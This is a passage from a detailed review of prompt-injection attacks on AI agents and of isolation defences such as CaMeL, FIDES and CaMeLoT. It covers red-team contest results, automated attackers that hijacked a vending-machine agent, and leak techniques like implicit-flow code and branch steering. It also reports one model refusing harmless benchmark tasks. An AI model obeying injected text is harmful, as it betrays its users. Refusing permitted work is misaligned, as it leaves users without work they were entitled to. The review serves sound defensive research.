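Attacks transferred mainly from strong models to weak ones. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none that had succeeded against the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker who works out how to beat the strongest model can therefore attack many others with little extra work.

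The contestants had more information than most criminals would, since they could read the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. The organisers also asked companies to switch off their filters, and most models ran without step-by-step reasoning. The contest therefore measured how well training alone holds up against informed attackers, not how often attacks succeed on finished products.

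Gray Swan has since repeated the contest with new scenarios. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026 and a three-week public bug bounty for attacks on complete agent products. The bounty should be a more realistic test, because contestants also have to get past any defences around the model. The prizes have grown too. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company offered $300,000 when it relaunched its arena in October.

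### How far newer models have changed the picture

By autumn 2026, most of the attacks saved from these contests no longer worked on the best models. Google DeepMind researchers put the success rate below 1% for recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in 2026, resisted every attack from the 2025 contest. This is real progress, but the saved attacks are static, and the organisers also give each company the ones that worked on its own models.

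OpenAI has also scaled up its training against live attackers. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write injections while training a varied group of other models to resist them. This used about as much computing power as the later stages of training for a recent GPT-5 model. When tested against GPT-5.1 on the scenarios from the 2025 contest, the attacking model found working attacks in far more cases than the human contestants had.

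In a more realistic trial, GPT-Red targeted an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, then used what it had learned on the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at that price, and cancel another customer's order. Defenders who follow Kerckhoffs's principle plan for attackers like this, who can practise in private before attacking the real system.

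OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. On the contest scenarios, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts then succeeded, a large improvement on earlier models. This rate is per attempt, so an attacker who keeps trying could have a higher overall chance of success. The rate also measures attacks from the same attacker that supplied the training examples. On harder sets of attacks and tasks that OpenAI had kept out of training, the model's resistance ranged from a little over 50% to 89%. GPT-5.6 also did worse in Trajectory Labs' test. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved".

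The newest test, reported in Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), used 16 copies of an attacking model in eight teams of two. The copies shared notes, looked up the best attempts so far, and started from a collection of strategies that had worked on an older Gemini model. Together they could make 320 attempts per scenario. Each injection tried to make the agent take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, such as recording someone's blood pressure when the user wanted to book a tutoring session. Because the actions were harmless, the test could measure a model's ability to ignore the wrong source separately from its ability to recognise harm.

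The table gives the share of 100 scenarios in which the attackers succeeded.

| Defending model | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 93% | 95% | 99% |
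| GLM-5.3 | 93% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 97% | 99% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon is much harder to hijack than the rest. But it lost its perfect score against Gemini 3.8 Flash when a stronger model attacked, just as Claude Opus 4.5 had lost its perfect score on computer use. Argon's losses also rose from 13 scenarios to 34 when the number of attempts roughly doubled, with no sign of levelling off. The last three models in the table, which have open weights, had almost no resistance.

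These rates don't measure how often attackers could steal data from Google's products, because the researchers had switched off the defences outside the Gemini models and used harmless goals. A model that would log a stranger's blood pressure might still refuse to send out a password. In a smaller trial by the same team, with AgentDojo's malicious goals and the outside defences on, GLM-5.3 succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts. With harmless goals, no outside defences and 150 attempts, the same attacker had succeeded against the same model about 89% of the time. Because several conditions changed at once, the results don't show which one made the difference.

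### Which defence has to hold

Learned defences have repeatedly looked strong against old attacks and then failed against attackers who studied them. Advocates of isolation expect future attackers to do the same, and infer that any system in which one failure would be a disaster needs another layer that holds when the model and its classifiers fail. Dziemian and colleagues take their contest as a reason to keep untrusted text away from the agent's control flow. Kurakin and colleagues are more tentative, writing that defences should "perhaps not rely on model-hardening alone".

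The 12 broken defences support this less firmly than people sometimes suppose. Nasr and colleagues point out that in image recognition research, the only training that gave meaningful protection used attacks optimised during the training itself. None of the training defences they broke worked that way, but GPT-Red's training does. The results for GPT-5.6 and Gemini 4 Argon are therefore better evidence about the best current models than StruQ's failure is. Those results are much better, but still not good enough for a layer that must never fail.

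Researchers have also tested isolation and permission systems mostly on static lists of attacks rather than adaptive ones, as Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. They attacked Progent, which checks each tool call against a policy. Progent cut the static attack's success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack designed to fool the model that writes Progent's policies succeeded only 2.6% of the time. This is weak support for Progent, since the researchers used one small model and one handwritten attack, which may have been less persuasive than the static one. The researchers' company also builds tools of this kind.

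*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a larger test, in which an adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets from models with nine different defence setups. Every setup that relied on the model eventually failed. Ordinary code that checked the model's replies before sending them leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. A developer who knows the secrets in advance can write such a check fairly easily, but nobody can write an equally simple check to decide whether an email should go to Bob.

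The main reply to the isolation argument is that a breakable defence can still be worth having if breaking it costs more than the attack would earn. People buy locks even though burglars can defeat most of them. Nasr and colleagues accept a version of this argument for filters, which they call limited but useful, since filters stop unsophisticated attacks.

The strength of this reply depends on how much harder the defence makes an attack. PIGuard raised the median number of queries from 13 to 46, which would hardly deter an attacker who automates them. Gemini 4 Argon was much harder to attack. Openly available models beat it in no more than about 3% of scenarios within 150 attempts. Only a version of Argon itself with its safety classifiers switched off did much better, and outsiders would not normally have access to that version. Hofer and colleagues likewise found that attacks developed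 on small open models did not work on GPT-5, and that attacking models with safety training sometimes refused to help.

A defence that makes attacks harder may make them unprofitable for a criminal who sends the same text to thousands of inboxes and hopes for small sums. It offers less protection to a company whose secrets are worth months of an attacker's effort. Attacks will also take less effort as open models improve, and once someone has developed one that works, others can copy it without repeating the work.

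## Keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans

Most adaptive tests have attacked a model that both reads the attacker's text and decides what to do next. Architectural isolation gives those two jobs to different models. The earliest design dates from 2023, and later ones also record where each value came from and check that record before every action.

### A planner that handles names instead of text

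In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed an assistant with three parts. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools, and the designer assumes it may "go rogue at any moment". A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools, stores the results and passes material between the two models.

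With Bob's document, the assistant would work like this:

1. The controller gives the privileged model the user's request and nothing else.
2. The privileged model calls the tool that finds the meeting notes. The controller runs it, stores the text under the name $VAR1, and reports only that $VAR1 now exists.
3. The privileged model requests Bob's email address from $VAR1. The controller gives the quarantined model the actual notes and stores its answer as $VAR2.
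4. The privileged model requests the document's name in the same way, and the controller stores it as $VAR3.
5. The privileged model fetches the file called $VAR3, which becomes $VAR4.
6. The privileged model sends $VAR4 to $VAR2. The controller fills in the real values and sends the email.

A planted request for the company's contracts reaches only the quarantined model. Even if that model follows the request, it can only return text, which the controller stores in $VAR2 or $VAR3.

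Willison allows one exception, for when the quarantined model sorts an email into one of a few fixed categories. The controller can check that the answer is on the list and then show it to the privileged model, because a category from a fixed list can't contain an injected instruction.

Willison called this proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and the protection fails if a single programming mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model. An attacker can also trick the user into leaking data. For example, a doctored summary might tell the user to paste a block of encoded text, which could contain private emails, into a website.

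### The right plan with the wrong address

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich pointed out a more basic flaw, which Willison accepted. The design doesn't stop the quarantined model from returning an altered address in step 3, which the controller then uses in step 6. This can happen even when the quarantined model works correctly, because the attacker's address is the one in the notes.

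The same weakness can expose data that the attacker never touched. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, analyses a plan in which the quarantined model reads both the user's private notes and an email from the attacker, and drafts a reply that the planner sends. An injection in the email can make the model quote the notes in the reply. Dongol gives a computer-checked proof that this design leaks, even though the attacker cannot trigger any extra tool calls.

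### CaMeL's program and its labels

The same Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich researchers built CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", to close this gap. The privileged model now writes a complete program, in a restricted form of Python, before anything has opened the notes. A simplified program for Bob's document might be:

```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting with Bob")
address  = ask_quarantined("Bob's email address", notes)
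title    = ask_quarantined("the document Bob requested", notes)
document = fetch_from_drive(title)
send_email(to=address, body="Here it is.", attachment=document)
```

A custom interpreter runs the program one line at a time and keeps a label with each value, which the researchers call a capability. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT* that the label records the value's sources and permitted readers.

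Suppose Bob, Carol and the user can read the notes, and Bob, Dan and the user can read the requested file. The labels would then be as follows.

| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| notes | notes file | user, Bob, Carol |
| address | notes file, quarantined model | user, Bob, Carol |
| title | notes file, quarantined model | user, Bob, Carol |
| document | drive, notes file, quarantined model | user, Bob |
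| body of the email | user's request | anyone |

The document's label includes the notes because the program used the title from the notes to choose which file to fetch. Carol cannot read the file and Dan cannot read the notes, so only the user and Bob can read both.

Before the last line runs, the interpreter applies the email tool's policy, a short piece of ordinary code that checks the proposed call and its labels. For example, the company's policy might allow an email if every recipient is permitted to read everything in it. If any recipient is not, the policy would block emails that include a document marked confidential and leave the rest for the user to decide.

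- If the notes are genuine, the address is Bob's. Bob is a permitted reader, so the interpreter sends the email.
- If an attacker has changed the address, the recipient is not a permitted reader. The interpreter stops and shows the user the unfamiliar address.
- If an attacker has changed the title to that of a confidential contract that only the user can read, Bob is no longer a permitted reader, and the interpreter blocks the email.

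This example favors CaMeL because Bob already has access to the file. People often request a document because they can't open it. If Bob lacked access, the interpreter would also stop when the address was really his, and the protection would depend on the user knowing his address and checking it.

The policy also protects secrecy better than it protects the user's task. If Carol could read both files, an attacker could replace Bob's address with Carol's and the email would go out. Carol would learn nothing new, but Bob would not get the document.

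### How labels combine

Let *R*(*x*) be the set of people who may read a value *x*, and *S*(*x*) its set of sources. If a program computes *z* from *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, then

*R*(*z*) = *R*(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ *R*(*x*ₙ) and *S*(*z*) = *S*(*x*₁) ∪ … ∪ *S*(*x*ₙ).

A derived value inherits the restrictions of all its inputs. Only someone who may read every input may read the result, and every source of an input is also a source of the result.

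Information-flow control, the branch of computer security behind these rules, treats them as one operation. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) write the label of a value *z* computed from *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ as ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(*x*ₙ), where ℓ is a value's label and ⊔ gives the least strict label that is at least as strict as each label it combines. The simplest labels have two levels. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes one pair for integrity (trusted and untrusted) and another for confidentiality (public and secret). Combining a trusted, secret value with an untrusted, public one gives a result that is untrusted and secret.

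The rule also covers the quarantined model's answers. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of its input a language model used, so the interpreter treats each answer as depending on the whole input. A summary of ten emails counts as secret if any of them is secret, even if the summary doesn't mention that email.

Dongol shows how strict this can be by adding labels to the plan that leaked the user's notes. The reply now counts as private because the quarantined model's input included the notes, and a monitor refuses to send it. No injection can leak the notes, whatever the model does. But the monitor also refuses a reply that contains nothing from the notes. Restrictions only accumulate, so a useful system needs an explicit way to lift them, such as the user's approval.

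### What each part guarantees

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) define a control-flow plan as a program, fixed in advance, that determines which tools run and in what order, given the results the tools return. They define a system as having control-flow integrity if it always stays within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data may select a branch in the plan but cannot add one.

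Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) define data-flow security as preventing untrusted data from manipulating the inputs to tool calls or the values that determine which branch runs. The dual-model pattern provides control-flow integrity but not data-flow security. CaMeL adds whatever data-flow protection its policies require, so without policies it provides only control-flow integrity.

| Part | What it guarantees | What the guarantee depends on |
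|---|---|---|
| Separate planner | Text in a file or tool result cannot add a step | The user's request contains no hostile text |
| Quarantined model without tools | A hijacked model can only return a wrong value | The planner never reads that value as free text |
| Labels | A value keeps the restrictions of everything it came from | The original labels are right and the interpreter misses no flow |
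| Policies | No tool call breaks a written rule | The rules cover the harm in question |

None of these guarantees depends on either model resisting an injection, so the attacker has to find a mistake in the right-hand column instead.

### When the request itself contains hostile text

Users sometimes paste text from a web page into a request without reading it closely. The planner then treats the pasted text as the user's own words.

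Systems with several agents can make this mistake automatically. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each running CaMeL without policies. One searched a database, another sent notifications, and an orchestrator assigned tasks to both. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. The database contained an injected instruction to send the data to an outside email address as well. The planners of the orchestrator and the database agent never read this instruction. But the orchestrator's program inserted the summary into its request to the notification agent, whose planner treated the whole request as a user's instructions and added an email to the outside address.

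Each agent had followed its own rules. A policy based on labels would probably not have helped the notification agent, because the attacker's address arrived in a request the agent treated as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues also argue formally that almost any such hierarchy of agents has this weakness if one of its tools returns untrusted data. They propose sending instructions and untrusted values through separate channels, so that the values keep their labels as they move between agents.

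### Labels and policies that people have to get right

Somebody has to write the policies and keep them up to date. The CaMeL paper lists this among the system's limitations, and Willison is "deeply nervous" about any design that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

Somebody also has to decide which sources to trust, and the right choice is not always obvious. Dongol points out that a calendar is not a trusted source if it accepts invitations from outsiders. An assistant's long-term memory may also be unsafe to trust. In a 2024 attack on ChatGPT, a web page or document made the assistant store an instruction that took effect in later conversations. When Dongol modelled the attack, a defence that trusted the memory leaked data, while one that treated it as untrusted did not.

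### Information that leaks through a choice

Tracking the labels on values is fairly easy, but a program can also reveal a secret through which branch it runs. Suppose a plan sends an outsider the number 1 if the quarantined model answers yes to a question, and 0 if it answers no. Both numbers are constants in the program, so they pass a label check. But if the quarantined model also has the user's private notes, an injection can make its answer depend on them. Dongol proves that the outsider can learn one fact about the notes in this way. CaMeL's strict mode is meant to prevent this leak by also labeling whatever depends on which branch runs.

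Even careful tracking of choices can miss something, as Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, show with a version of a decades-old puzzle. CaMeL blocks a program that emails an outsider only if a customer's bank balance is above some threshold. But consider this one:

```
tmp = True
rich = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(outsider, "rich!")
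```

If the balance is high, *tmp* becomes false and the interpreter labels it secret. The program then skips the assignment to *rich*, so *rich* stays true and keeps its public label, and the interpreter sends the email. If the balance is low, *rich* becomes false and no email goes out. The outsider can therefore learn whether the balance is high by seeing whether an email arrives.

Garby and colleagues found another gap in the ordinary Python loop that reruns a CaMeL program after a failure. The labels do not cover this loop, and whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret. Enough reruns could reveal the whole secret.

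Both leaks require a program with an unusual structure. CaMeL's planner writes its program from the user's request alone, so an attacker who controls only the notes has no direct way to make it write such a program. The gaps weaken the claim of a complete guarantee more than they weaken everyday security. They also show why the assumption that the interpreter tracks every flow needs proof.

Garby and colleagues prove a form of noninterference, which means that changing a secret cannot change what an outsider observes. They prove it for a small programming language of their own, in which an agent can prompt models, keep conversations separate and run code that a model has written. The theorem doesn't cover what someone could infer from whether a program finishes. The proof assistant Lean has checked the proof, which covers the interpreter that actually calls the model.

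### Disclosures that the user wants

Noninterference is too strict for many assistants because their job includes sharing information with outsiders. Garby and colleagues let a programmer write explicit exceptions. Dongol compares an agent with an imaginary one that runs the same plan under the same checks but never obeys an injection. The real agent is "relatively secure" if an attacker can't use injections to distinguish between two possible secrets that the imaginary agent would keep indistinguishable.

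Suppose the user has told an assistant to send their calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An injected command to send the calendar passes the test because an ordinary meeting request would reveal the same information, but an injected command to include a password reset code fails.

Dongol acknowledges a limit of this definition. A service might let an outsider guess a PIN and reveal only whether the guess is right. If an injection made it reveal the whole PIN, the service would still count as relatively secure, because an outsider could already tell any two PINs apart by guessing one of them. Dongol therefore also defines a stricter version.

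### FIDES and planning one action at a time

Writing a complete program in advance is awkward when the next step depends on what the agent finds. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planner choose one action, learn something about the result and then choose the next. If part of a result has a stricter label than the planner's conversation so far, FIDES stores that part in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can read everything else. In a list of emails, for example, it might see trustworthy timestamps but only variable names for the subjects and bodies.

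Suppose the user wants the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. The planner's next step depends on whether a request exists, so it has the quarantined model answer yes or no. The software prevents the model from outputting anything else. The planner reads the answer. If it is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool.

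The emails have now influenced the planner, but only by one bit. An attacker can use that bit to trigger an unwanted event, as an ordinary fake invitation might, but not to introduce a new task. FIDES adds the type of each answer to the answer's label, with the types ordered from yes-or-no to choice from a list to free text. A policy can then accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email and reject free text from the same email.

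Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The first allows a consequential action only if the decision to take it and the values it uses come from trusted sources. The second allows data to be sent only to people who are permitted to read it. A developer can loosen the first policy, for instance by requiring a trusted recipient for a message but accepting an untrusted body. For Bob's document, this rule would block the attacker's address because it comes from the untrusted notes. It would block Bob's real address for the same reason, unless the user or a trusted directory supplied it.

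FIDES guarantees what Costa and colleagues call explicit secrecy. It stops the agent from copying secret data to the wrong place, but an observer may still learn something about the data from which actions the agent takes. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would more or less rule out any publicly visible action after the agent had read something secret.

In Costa and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a static attack succeeded 152 times against an ordinary planner, 21 times against FIDES with its policy checks switched off, and never against FIDES with the checks on. Hiding text in variables was therefore not enough, since the planner could still open them. The tests are better evidence for enforcement than for labelling, because the researchers marked as untrusted exactly those fields that at least one of the benchmark's attacks used, and a company doesn't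 know in advance where its attackers will put their text.

### Six patterns for narrower agents

Many products don't need a planner that can write programs. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so they ask what more limited agents can do safely. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They describe six ways to apply this principle.

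| Pattern | How it works | A use for it | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | A model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | A shop's chatbot finds a customer's last order | A hostile request can select the wrong action |
| Plan, then execute | A model fixes the list of tool calls before reading any data | Sending today's schedule to the user's boss | Change the text of the email |
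| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each file and gives a restricted answer, which other software or another model then combines | Finding this month's invoices for the accounts department | Get its own file counted as an invoice |
| Dual model | The planner handles only names for text that a quarantined model reads | Extracting an address from a message and writing to it | Supply a wrong address |
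| Code, then execute | The planner writes a program, as in CaMeL | Booking an appointment with a service provider | Change values in the program, unless a policy prevents it |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | A car dealer's chatbot quotes current offers | Affect the search for offers, but not the wording of the quote |

Unlike the other patterns, context minimisation guards against the user, or against text the user has pasted in. In the car dealer's case, a customer might try to talk the chatbot into a huge discount. To prevent this, the model first turns the customer's message into a database search, and the system then removes the message from the context before the model writes the quote.

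A fixed plan protects less than it seems to if its tools are powerful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that tidies a user's files and whose fixed plan uses only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. An injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. In their safer version, a separate model handles each file and can only answer yes or no or choose from a fixed set of categories. A hostile file can then affect only where the assistant puts that file.

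An email assistant is harder to restrict because its output has to be free text. If the user replies to an attacker's message, an injection hidden in that message could make the assistant look up private information and encode it in the reply as invisible characters. Neither a fixed plan nor a quarantined model prevents this, and even a user who reads the draft carefully could miss it.

### Checking the plan before it runs

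CaMeL checks a tool call only when the program reaches it, so an agent may do most of a long job before a policy stops it, and someone may have to undo that work. CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues presented in September 2026, adds a check before the program starts. It translates the program into a diagram of all the states the program could pass through, and a tool called a model checker searches those states for a policy violation.

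The rules are in temporal logic, which can express what must hold at every moment or eventually. One of them is

AG(call_send_direct_message ⇒ recipient_trusted),

where AG means "at every point on every possible path". It requires a trusted recipient whenever the program sends a direct message. Nikolaou and colleagues apply it to a program that reads a chat channel, gets the quarantined model to find Bob's email address there, and sends him a message. The address comes from the quarantined model, so it counts as untrusted and the program breaks the rule. The model checker returns the exact sequence of steps that leads to the violation, and CaMeLoT turns it into feedback for the planner, which tries again. A better program might take Bob's address from a trusted list of contacts.

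The check happens before anyone knows what is in the channel, so it rejects the program even if Bob's address there is correct.

Temporal rules can also cover the order of steps, which a CaMeL policy does not naturally express because it examines one call at a time. A security team might require its agent to confirm which computer is affected before disconnecting it, or to resolve or escalate every incident it opens. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven such rules and, for each, a plan that broke it. CaMeLoT caught all seven violations, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose most of the rules because CaMeL could not express them, so the result illustrates the difference between the systems but doesn't measure how often it matters.

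CaMeLoT does not replace the checks during the run. It can reject a safe program because it assumes that a loop may repeat any number of times. Nikolaou and colleagues tried to reproduce CaMeL's 28 policies for tools in AgentDojo and could fully check 22 in advance. The other six depended on facts that exist only while the program is running, such as who has access to a shared file.

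## What separation costs and which attacks remain

Isolated agents often fail to do something the user wanted, as when CaMeLoT rejects a program that would have used Bob's real address. They also use more computing power, and somebody has to write their rules. An attacker who can't add steps to the plan can still influence what happens within it.

### Unfinished tasks

CaMeL's designers reported that their system completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to *CaMeL* (2026), Aktagon's summary of the design. Other researchers have since measured larger drops in task completion. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies on a version of AgentDojo that divides each job among several agents. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, ran it with policies on 15 open models, 13 of them with 12 billion parameters or fewer. The table gives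 the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Tested by | Model | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL's designers | not given | 84% | 77% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | Claude Fable 5 (45 tasks) | 91.1% | 84.4% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% |
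| Xu and colleagues | Average of 15 open models | 59.4% | 24.9% |

The row for Claude Fable 5 leaves out tasks with refusals. Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks in this benchmark, perhaps because it associated them with prompt injection.

Weaker models lose more partly because they have to write a working program. In 68% of cases, Granite-4.2-8B, one of the models Xu and colleagues tested, failed to produce a program that ran, even with up to ten rounds of repair. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similarly low figure for CaMeL, 29 of 97 tasks. Both papers promote rival defences, so their authors had little reason to get the best results from CaMeL, although both used its designers' code.

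Peters-Gill and colleagues expect the loss to shrink as models improve. Results from their second benchmark, on industrial equipment maintenance, only partly support this. GPT-5.5 lost 5.4 percentage points there, but Fable 5 lost 21.4, more than the much older GPT-4.1.

GPT-5.5 also resisted all 949 attacks in the AgentDojo test without CaMeL. In this test, isolation therefore lowered its score by 13 points without stopping any attack that would otherwise have succeeded. But the attacks were static, and contestants in public competitions have beaten every leading model they attacked. The case for isolating a strong model therefore depends on attackers this benchmark doesn't include.

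One drawback of separation is the routine engineering work it requires. A planner has to write code to handle a tool's output before receiving any, so Peters-Gill and colleagues added the exact output format to every tool's description. A company would have to do this once for each of its tools.

### The price of policies

Much of the loss comes from the policies. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. It completed 66.7% of runs with GPT-5.2 and 70.8% with MiMo-v2.5 when the policies were off, but only 37.5% with either model when they were on. The sample is small, but another group found a comparable drop when it enforced similar policies on AgentDojo's Slack tasks with its own system. That group noted that many tasks need data to move in ways "no secure policy would admit".

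The policies did stop attacks, though there were few to stop. Five of 622 attacks succeeded without them and none of 588 with them.

Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, completed 75% of runs on GPT-5.2 with its checks on. It relies on endorsement, in which the planner declares in advance that it will accept certain untrusted data for a certain purpose. Two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Endorsement lets the agent complete more tasks by trusting data that an attacker might control, so it carries some risk. But the planner chooses what to endorse before it can read anything hostile, and an auditor can find every endorsement in the program.

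### Tokens and waiting time

With GPT-4o, CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). Xu and colleagues measured an average of 93,700 tokens per task on their open models, compared with 28,000 without a defence. Repairing broken programs accounts for part of the difference.

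The delay can be a bigger problem than the financial cost. *AttriGuard* (2026), which presents another rival defence, timed agents while they were under attack. A Gemini model took 165 seconds per task with CaMeL and 11 without it, while a Llama model took 105 seconds with it and 14 without. The extra time matters little in a job that runs overnight, but it is a problem when a person is waiting for an answer.

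### When the email contains the plan

If a user asks an assistant to pay the bill in an attached file, the planner can write the payment step in advance and leave the quarantined model to find the amount and the payee. If the user asks it to do whatever an email says, the planner can't write the steps in advance, because they are in text it must not read. Foerster and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of keeping planning strictly separate from untrusted data.

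In Garby and colleagues' tests, CaMeL's planner bypassed this separation. One banking task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With the policies off, the planner wrote a loop that matched each instruction in the file to one of the agent's tools and then used that tool. An attack succeeded once on each of the two models.

The loop arguably had control-flow integrity, since the file only determined which existing branches ran. But those branches covered every tool, so whoever wrote the file controlled the agent. A fixed plan protects the user only if it allows much less than the agent's tools make possible.

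Milder versions of the problem are common. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of the unfinished tasks failed because the planner had fixed its plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can add a step when it gets a surprising result, while an isolated one can only follow branches that the planner foresaw. In several cases, one agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a different machine or period, which the program that had called it used anyway.

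The user can always read the email, decide what to do and type a new request. That is reasonable for one email but defeats the purpose of an assistant meant to handle hundreds.

### An agent that has to watch the screen

Some agents operate a computer as a person does, by looking at a screenshot, clicking or typing, and looking again. Any screenshot might contain an attacker's text, so isolation seems incompatible with how these agents work. To solve this, Foerster and colleagues have the planner write instructions for every situation it can foresee before any model looks at the screen.

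In one example, the user wants to browse a database of natural products. The planner has no access to the screen or to the quarantined models' outputs, so its program first has a quarantined vision model describe the screen. Another quarantined model compares the description with a guess, such as that a browser is showing a website, and returns OK, fail or unknown. The program has separate branches for a website, an empty browser tab and the desktop, each with further checks and fallbacks. When the program needs to click on something, the vision model supplies the coordinates.

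These plans are far larger than the ones CaMeL writes for AgentDojo.

| Average per plan | AgentDojo | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 39.7 |
| Branches that depend on a quarantined model's output | 1.9 | 24.2 |

About half of the tool calls in a computer-use plan are fallbacks that any one run never reaches. The planner also needed a lot of guidance, including instructions to observe, verify and then act, and routines for common obstacles such as cookie notices. The agent solved 35 of 60 tasks in at least one of three attempts with this guidance and the verdict tool, compared with 11 when it had generic instructions and no verdict tool.

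### What the computer-use scores mean

The researchers tested their agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. They measured performance as pass@*k*, the share of tasks an agent solves in at least one of *k* attempts. They report that isolation retained up to 57% of a frontier model's performance and improved that of small models by up to 19%.

Foerster and colleagues calculated the 57% from the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without isolation. An isolated agent with Claude as its vision model solved 31 of them (28.4%) on the first attempt and 62 (56.9%) at least once in five attempts. Five independent attempts with a 28.4% chance of success each would have solved 81%, so the agent was probably failing some tasks consistently. The comparison favours isolation by giving the isolated agent five attempts to Claude's one, but it also disadvantages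 isolation by excluding tasks that Claude had failed without it. Claude scored only 37.7% without isolation because the researchers limited it to 15 steps per task. Its published score with 50 steps is 58.1%.

The 19% is a relative gain, from 24.4% to 29.0% of tasks solved, for the small open model UI-TARS-1.5-7B. But the model had one attempt at each task without isolation and three with it. Both figures also include 30 tasks that the benchmark counts as solved by default. On the other 339 tasks, the model solved 60 without isolation. With isolation, it solved slightly fewer on the first attempt, 51, and 77 in three attempts.

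An agent that plans without seeing the screen can still solve many tasks. The planner seems to matter more than the vision model that processes the screen. On the same 60 tasks, agents with three very different vision models solved between 39 and 41 in five attempts. When the researchers compared nine planners on 17 tasks, the best solved 12 and the worst 4.

A company can benefit from pass@5 only if it can tell which attempt worked and if the failed attempts do no harm. An agent can format a document five times and keep the best version, but it can't safely place an order five times.

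Writing the whole plan at the start adds fairly few tokens. CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent on the 17 tasks. An adapted version of FIDES, which calls its planner again at every step, used 29.6 times as many, and its success rate on the larger set was about the same as CaMeL's.

### Steering a plan that nobody can change

An attacker can try to exploit any branch that depends on an observation. Foerster and colleagues call an attack branch steering when it makes the quarantined model misreport what is on the screen, so that the program takes a branch meant for a different situation. In their demonstration, an advertisement contained a fake cookie notice. The agent's plan, like most plans for web browsing, included finding and dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the fake one and reached the attacker's site without departing from its plan.

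CaMeL's policies can't easily prevent this. A policy for an email tool can check the recipient, but a click consists only of coordinates, and the same coordinates might close a notice on one page and delete an account on another. Evaluating the click requires knowing what is under the pointer, and that information comes from the model the attacker has fooled. Foerster and colleagues suggest that future systems translate clicks into meaningful actions before checking them.

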